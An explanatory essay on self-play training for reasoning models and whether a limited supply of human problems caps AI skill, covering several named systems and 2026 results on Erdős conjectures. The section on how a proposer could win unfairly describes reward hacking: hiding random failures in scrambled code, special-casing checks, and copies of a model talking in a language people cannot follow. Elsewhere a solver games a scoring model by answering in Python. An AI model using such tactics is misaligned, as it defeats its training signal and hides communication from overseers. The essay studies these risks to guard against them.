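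Results on unfamiliar games raise the same doubt. In Pig Dice, which was not a training game, the untrained 4B model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6%. Training on noughts and crosses, for example, probably taught the model to give usable answers rather than how to play a dice game. The trained models still differed in skill, since the one trained on poker won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games against the other two.

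To find out which reasoning habits carry over from games to mathematics, Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three of them in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for it. The researchers chose these habits after seeing the results. The habits became more common as scores rose, but this does not show that they caused the improvement.

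Transfer from ordinary training is often weak. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but left programming and science results almost unchanged. The largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain outside the training subject comes from the format of the answer. SPIRAL's evidence for transfer would be stronger if its gains remained when the untrained model got full credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

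Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on well-designed games instead of collected problems. Gains also began to level off in longer runs, even though the opponent improved along with the model.

### Breaking and repairing software

Software offers something closer to useful work than noughts and crosses does. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a system from Meta in which one model both inserts bugs into real code repositories and repairs them. The system starts with only the repository and the software needed to run it. Each round works as follows:

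1. The proposer explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and changes or removes code so that some of them fail. It then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
2. A program checks the bug. Enough tests must pass before the change, and enough of those must fail after it. Restoring any one of the changed files must make at least one failing test pass, so that every changed file matters.
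3. The solver receives the broken code and the tests that the proposer removed, and has to make them pass. The program deletes the repository's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before marking the repair.
4. If a repair fails, the code it leaves behind can become a new bug for the solver.

The solver earns 1 for a complete repair and −1 otherwise. The proposer gets −1 for a bug that fails the checks. For a valid bug with solve rate s, it gets

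r = 1 − 1.8 × s if 0 < s < 1, and r = −0.8 if s is 0 or 1

This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. With eight attempts per bug, the average reward is therefore highest at the same true solve rate for both, about 26%.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so at least the first gain is much larger than the noise. Both tests describe the problems in ordinary language, and the solver never saw such descriptions in training.

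At every stage of training, the model also outperformed one that practised on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and tests. People still contributed a great deal, since they wrote the code, and the repositories already contained the tests that define a correct repair.

Further experiments show which parts mattered:

- **Instructions.** A proposer that simply had instructions to insert bugs mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Instructions to remove whole blocks of code worked better. Mixing these with instructions to undo past changes from the repository's history worked best.
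- **Fresh bugs.** A solver that trained only on bugs from an earlier self-play run did worse than one whose proposer kept writing new ones.
- **Solve-rate reward.** Rewarding the proposer for any bug that passed the checks worked almost as well as rewarding it for difficulty. The researchers suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

Even without that reward the tasks keep changing, as in Absolute Zero, because both roles share parameters.

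### How a proposer could win unfairly

Wei and colleagues also explain why more self-play of this kind won't necessarily lead to results like those in Go. Suppose the proposer hides a line of code that makes the program fail at random 74% of the time, and scrambles the whole repository so that nobody can find the line. The solver then succeeds 26% of the time whatever it does. The proposer gets its highest possible average reward, and the solver has nothing to learn.

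Banning random numbers would not solve the problem. The hidden line could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code. That number would differ from one repair to the next but stay the same each time the test runs on the same repair. The line could also make an exception for the original code, so that the bug passes the checks.

A proposer with less freedom could still keep the solve rate at the target level by concentrating on one narrow skill, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. It could also chain familiar tasks together. A solver that succeeds at each task 80% of the time completes six in a row 26% of the time, so a chain of six earns the best reward without containing anything new.

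These strategies are theoretical, and the researchers doubt a model would find the most extreme ones without understanding its own training set-up. They still recommend basing the tasks on large and varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve ordinary language, because two copies of a model can understand each other in a language people cannot follow.

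### Targets that the model has never solved

*GASP* keeps the tasks relevant by starting from real programming problems. Its proposer and solver are the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Absolute Zero used. Of 601 contest problems, the team kept 146 that the model failed in all 100 attempts, both before and during several ordinary training runs.

The proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier task based on a similar idea. If the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts, the proposer writes a harder version without seeing the target again, and the solver has to succeed on 10% to 50% of attempts at that version. A program computes the expected outputs, and a separate check rejects near-duplicates of earlier tasks.

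| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and the real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

The test has 216 problems, so GASP's lead of 2.5 points over Absolute Zero is five or six problems. The researchers also used these problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, which probably inflates the scores of their own runs. However, GASP trained for far fewer steps than Absolute Zero and was still improving when training stopped.

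GASP solved 11 of the 146 targets across three runs, but no single run solved more than six. The model often solved a target at one point in training and failed it at the next, so it had not mastered these problems. Absolute Zero solved none, but this was guaranteed because the team had filtered out the problems that model could solve.

One sequence of tasks shows how the guidance can fail. The target task used a grid in which a man in iron armour has to stop whenever he reaches a square next to a magnet. The easier task was to find the largest connected open area in a maze, a sensible first step. The harder version added diagonal connections, which the target does not have, and left out the stopping rule that makes the target difficult. The researchers note that the proposer often adds constraints instead of finding the underlying idea.

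### Questions from documents the solver cannot see

Liu, Jin and colleagues try to keep the questions varied and the answers reliable by taking both from documents. In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage and writes a question and answer from it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far away a star must be for an alien moon to cover it exactly in an eclipse.

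The proposer's reward depends on the variance v = s(1 − s) of the solver's eight results:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

It reaches 1 when half of the attempts succeed, and falls to 0.37 when one in eight succeeds and to 0.04 when none do. The table shows averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and the SPICE team ran all the methods.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
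|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8% | 43.0% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% |
| Fixed 32-billion-parameter model as proposer | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% |

In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered the 4B model's result from 43.9% to 40.7%. The fixed proposer did nearly as well as SPICE with the 4B model but was the weakest method with the 8B model, perhaps because its questions were less suited to a stronger solver.

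SPICE's proposer appears to have become better at setting hard questions. A solver from step 200 solved 55% of the proposer's questions at first, but only 35% of those from later proposers. Solvers also improved, and later ones raised the solve rate on the step-200 proposer's questions from 55% to 85%.

Hiding the passage also lets the proposer write unfair questions. Suppose a four-option question asks what the author did next, which only someone who has read the passage could know. A solver that guesses is right 25% of the time, and the question earns about 0.68 on average under the formula. A fair question that the solver can answer half the time earns about 0.91. The proposer is instructed to write questions that are solvable without the passage, but the program checks only their format.

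### Requests designed to make the solver fail

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes the most directly adversarial of these systems. The proposer writes a request in ordinary language, the solver answers it several times, and a separate model scores the answers. The solver tries to raise the average score and the proposer tries to lower it. The game is zero-sum, like chess, but the model's scores decide the outcome instead of fixed rules.

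The proposer's requests became harder partly because they became unreasonable. After 500 steps, one request was for an explanation of how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 steps, one was for instructions to build a working submarine with a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, one was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

In some runs, the game degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit one scoring model by answering most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful.

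The team used two safeguards. A penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps the proposer from writing meaningless text. A copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the request is clear and the response useful. Both players receive this rating as extra reward, so both gain from a sensible exchange and the game is no longer zero-sum.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against the original model's. The full method won 40.6% of comparisons, the version without the quality rating won 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing collection of requests, won 40.9%. The original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, because some end in ties. Self-play therefore improved the model nearly as much as training on Alpaca did. The quality rating added little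 to the score and mainly kept longer runs from degenerating.

### Does the opponent have to improve?

| System | What the opponent needs to stay challenging | How it could win unfairly | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Better moves, until play is perfect | A flaw in the game's program | Fixed rules |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | Bugs that the solver sometimes fails to repair | Random failures in scrambled code | Checks on each bug, real repositories and limited training |
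| GASP | Tasks within a range of solve rates | Extra constraints or repeated tasks | Real targets and a check for near-copies |
| SPICE | Questions that the solver gets right half the time | Questions that depend on the hidden passage | Answers from documents and little reward for impossible questions |
| Language Self-Play | Requests that receive low scores | Impossible or meaningless requests | A penalty for drift and a quality rating |

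Of the five systems, only SPIRAL requires the opponent to become stronger, as Go does, and its games are so small that this requirement soon ends. In the other four, the proposer may well improve because it shares parameters with the solver, but it would earn just as much reward for a task that is hard for a bad reason.

The safeguards block particular tricks, but the proposer still has an incentive to find new ones. So while a Go program can keep training for as long as its opponent improves, Wei and colleagues want a proposer to stay well short of its best strategy.

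## Does a finite supply cap reasoning at the human level?

In its strong form, the worry about stored problems is that they hold reasoning models near the human level. The argument needs three premises:

1. A model gains skill only from problems at the edge of its ability, which it solves on some attempts and fails on others.
2. Such problems come from people.
3. People cannot write or check problems far beyond their own ability.

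If all three are true, a model stops improving once it can solve every problem that people can set and mark. This conclusion does not follow if any of them is false.

### Who holds which part

Zhao and colleagues, who built Absolute Zero, come closest to making the whole argument. They point out that a leading model has no stronger model to imitate, and warn that human tasks may teach little to a system that surpasses people. But they describe this as a hypothetical future, and their experiments cannot test it because they use a 7-billion-parameter model, which still has plenty to learn from human problems.

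David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that strong models have nearly used up the human data that can still improve them in mathematics, coding and science. They say new data has to get better as the learner does, because "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". A generator that only produces three-digit multiplication problems is static in this sense.

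Silver and Sutton also use the word "ceiling", but for a different problem. They mean the limit that arises when a person rates an answer without seeing its consequences, so the agent gets no credit for a strategy the rater fails to appreciate. A proof checker avoids this limit. Their main example is AlphaProof, which was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. Most of the theorems it practised on were translations of problems that people had written, so the example shows how far a model can get on human problems when a machine checks its proofs.

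Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's self-driving work, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that there was "no equivalent of self-playing LLMs". He asked why one model could not write increasingly hard problems for another to solve, and said he had not seen this done convincingly. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL had all appeared by then, so he was either unaware of them or unconvinced by their results. He expected such training to arrive, so he did not see its absence as a permanent limit.

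### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

People can easily write problems that they cannot solve. For example, someone can multiply two prime numbers and ask for the factors. With two 10-digit primes, checking the answer takes one long multiplication, or about 100 products of single digits. A solver who tries possible divisors one at a time may need billions of attempts. Faster methods exist, but no known method is practical on ordinary computers when the primes have several hundred digits.

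Other tasks need no known answer. A programmer can ask for a faster kernel (a small program that does a chip's heavy arithmetic) and set a running time that no one has achieved. Timing the new kernel shows its speed, and comparing its output with that of the slow version catches most wrong programs. In Lean, a person can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking it a generator–verifier gap. Some open problems have this gap because the solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes a collection of such problems, each with its own checking program. Paying mathematicians is the project's main cost because writing the problems and programs takes so much work.

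Adamczewski and Bloom also list the method's limits. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and have no object to test. The checking programs can be wrong, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

Lean covers much more of mathematics, because it can check a proof of any statement that someone can write in it. But the amount of work needed to write the proof varies enormously. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

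Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof accepted by Lean confirms only the exact statement Lean was given. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant, and whether the result is new or important. These questions matter less for training, since a difficult theorem is good practice even if, because of a translation error, it isn't the intended one.

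In mathematics and programming, people can write problems they are far from able to solve, and check the answers. But such a problem helps train a model only if easier problems lead up to it. A model asked to factorise a 600-digit number will fail every time and learn nothing. Shorter numbers would produce some successes, but the model would be practising a skill as narrow as long multiplication.

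### What practice on easier problems can do

Models can also improve on hard problems by practising on easier ones. Suppose a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and that each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per step | 10-step problems solved | 500-step problems solved | Groups of 8 rollouts with mixed results on 10-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.7% | 55% |
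| 99.9% | 99% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 95% | 0.8% |

A model that practised only on 10-step problems could go from almost never solving 500-step problems to usually solving them. The last column shows that this gets harder because fewer and fewer groups provide a signal. The calculation also assumes that the long problem needs only familiar steps. If it needs a new idea, making the old steps more reliable will not help. Sundaram and colleagues found some direct evidence of upward transfer. After practising on easier problems, their small model improved on problems it had previously failed in all 128 attempts.

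The range of problems a model can solve also depends on how long it may work. On the 100 research conjectures that Moalla and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 66 with a spending limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 50 with a limit under $0.30 and 64 with a limit of $4.89. Neither model received further training between its two results.

Longer attempts could also supply training material. AlphaZero's network learns from the result of its own search, which is better than its first guess. A language model could similarly train on proofs it found slowly, to find similar ones faster. This extra practice would require computation and a reliable checker, but no new problems from people. The method would stop working when even very long attempts failed.

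### Work that has no cheap check

The claim that people cannot check work beyond their own ability is more convincing outside mathematics and programming. Even in mathematics, marking ordinary written proofs is slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a test using research problems whose solutions had never been published. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts for each, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. By comparison, DeepSeek's training run needed marks for 5.3 million responses. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

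Silver and Sutton propose using measured consequences as rewards, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. No human judge has to recognise good advice in advance, so the reward does not limit the agent to expert-level advice.

Waiting for measurements could make training too slow. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 training steps, each of which used the results of the step before. If every step had to wait a week for a measurement, the run would last 200 years. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of its actions. The agent could then practise faster, but errors in the model would affect what it learned.

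A limit near the human level is most plausible in work such as writing, strategy or giving advice, where the quickest way to mark an answer is to ask a person. People can pose any number of questions about strategy, but they have few ways to recognise an answer better than the judge's own, so more problems would not remove the limit.

### Open problems that models solved in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to settle mathematical questions that no person had answered, which put the argument to a direct test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten results on long-standing problems and notes that in May an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

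Announcements like these are hard to assess because companies rarely say how many problems their models attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed their list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. He picked those he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

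Five models each made one attempt to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models settled none. Epoch then ran more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and the model settled three more.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
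|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548, on trees inside dense graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have without containing a given one | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | Unsettled | None | – |

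Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For these two sets the fraction is 8/16 and 7/16, and the best earlier construction had reduced it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

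Failed attempts cost far more than successful ones. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the more than $220,000 that all of Epoch's attempts cost. The ten results that OpenAI announced earlier reportedly took about $2,000 of computing, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

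On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. That suggests a success rate of very roughly 9%, though one group can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

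Many of the results have Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors, and the independent mathematicians it consulted have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first corrections. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722. The true number with errors is probably higher, because experts need months to read so much work.

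Bloom's list is a firmer measure because its length cannot be changed to suit the results. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of those solutions.

### What the solved problems imply

These results are strong evidence against a cap at the level of existing problem sets. Models had exhausted FrontierMath Tier 4 by September, and they also solved problems with no known answer. The solutions to those problems could not have been in a training set, so the models' skill carried over from whatever OpenAI trained them on.

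These results are weaker evidence against a cap at what people could achieve with enough effort, because people may have been able to solve these problems even though they had not. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Other problems that AI solved were famous and had resisted many attempts, including the conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May. But even a famous problem can have a simple solution that everyone missed, and experts have only begun to study the new proofs.

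The results also cannot show which kind of practice produced the ability, because the leading laboratories do not publish the tasks they train on. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used, but not the prompts. Three explanations fit what is known:

- **Human-written problems.** The model may have become more reliable on ordinary problems and so able to complete much longer arguments.
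- **Generated problems.** The model may have practised on tasks that programs or other models wrote, as in RLVE or Self-Guided Self-Play.
- **Computing.** A larger model, or one that worked for longer, may have got more out of the same problems.

Epoch's tests offer some evidence that more time was not the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at Problems 74 and 126, while the other four models each failed their single attempt at each problem with the same nominal budget. Astra's size or training must have made the difference, but the tests cannot separate the two. To do so, a laboratory would have to train two copies of one model with equal computing, one on human problems and one on generated ones, and give both the same open conjectures. In Absolute Zero's comparisons, which come closest to this, both kinds of practice led to similar scores, but the models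 were small and the tests much easier.

### Open problems as a source of practice

The remaining premise is that useful problems have to come from people. This is false if taken literally, because models already learn from problems written by generators and proposers. He, Chen and colleagues even call the supply unbounded. But people designed the generators, chose the target theorems and wrote the software that the self-play systems started from. It is more plausible that people have to supply the directions in which new problems are worth writing.

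Open research problems are one source of such directions, but few exist in checkable form. Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems, solved and unsolved, and another collection has 492 conjectures about number sequences that a program translated into Lean. DeepSeek's training set, by comparison, held about 208,000 problems.

Most open problems would also be poor material for direct training. In Epoch's repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures every time and three some of the time. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the others, and all of them failed. If those attempts are typical, the average solve rate on these problems is probably below 2%. Sixteen attempts at $300 each would cost $4,800 per problem, or about $326,000 for one pass through the list, and nearly all of that money would go to failed attempts that provide no training signal.

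An open problem also loses some of its value once someone solves it, because later models may train on the published proof. A problem can provide more training if it also serves as a target for easier conjectures, as in Self-Guided Self-Play.

Choosing good problems may be harder to automate than solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures only the ability to solve problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a language model judged which lemmas were worth proving, but it used rules that people had written.

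### Whether supply sets the pace

In the weak version of the argument, a limited supply only slows progress and makes it uneven. On this view, models should improve slowly where useful problems have run out and quickly where new ones are easy to make and check.

The evidence on whether a limited supply of problems slows progress is mixed. In *CUA-GYM*, a larger pool of tasks raised the level that a model reached, and laboratories pay up to thousands of dollars for a single task. In mathematics, models have largely mastered the old archives, but progress shows no sign of slowing. The number of solved conjectures on Bloom's list went from none to 17 in about two months. Supply may still matter, because laboratories may have kept up the pace by spending more on new problems.

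The unevenness across fields is easier to see. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel observed that coding dominated AI companies' revenue from selling model access to developers, while consultants and accountants seemed to gain little. The supply argument can explain this, since tests can mark code automatically and nothing similar marks a consultant's advice.

Karpathy gave a different explanation. Code is text, the internet is full of it, and programmers already had tools that show exactly what has changed, whereas slides have a visual layout and no comparable tools. Patel replied that models also struggled with text-only tasks. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried many ways of getting them to write good flashcards, including extra training on examples, and was never satisfied. Karpathy agreed that text alone is not enough and suggested that code is more structured than ordinary writing.

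The flashcards fit the supply argument better than Karpathy's first explanation, because no program can check whether a flashcard is good. But revenue is a poor measure of ability, because it also depends on what customers will pay for, and programmers were early and willing buyers. The interview also took place a year before the results on Erdős's problems.

The Erdős problems show that a good checker is not enough. Lean can check a proof of any of the 68 conjectures, yet 51 were still open at the end of October. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in every attempt and made no verified progress on most of the others, whereas it would have done about equally well on all of them if checking were the only obstacle.
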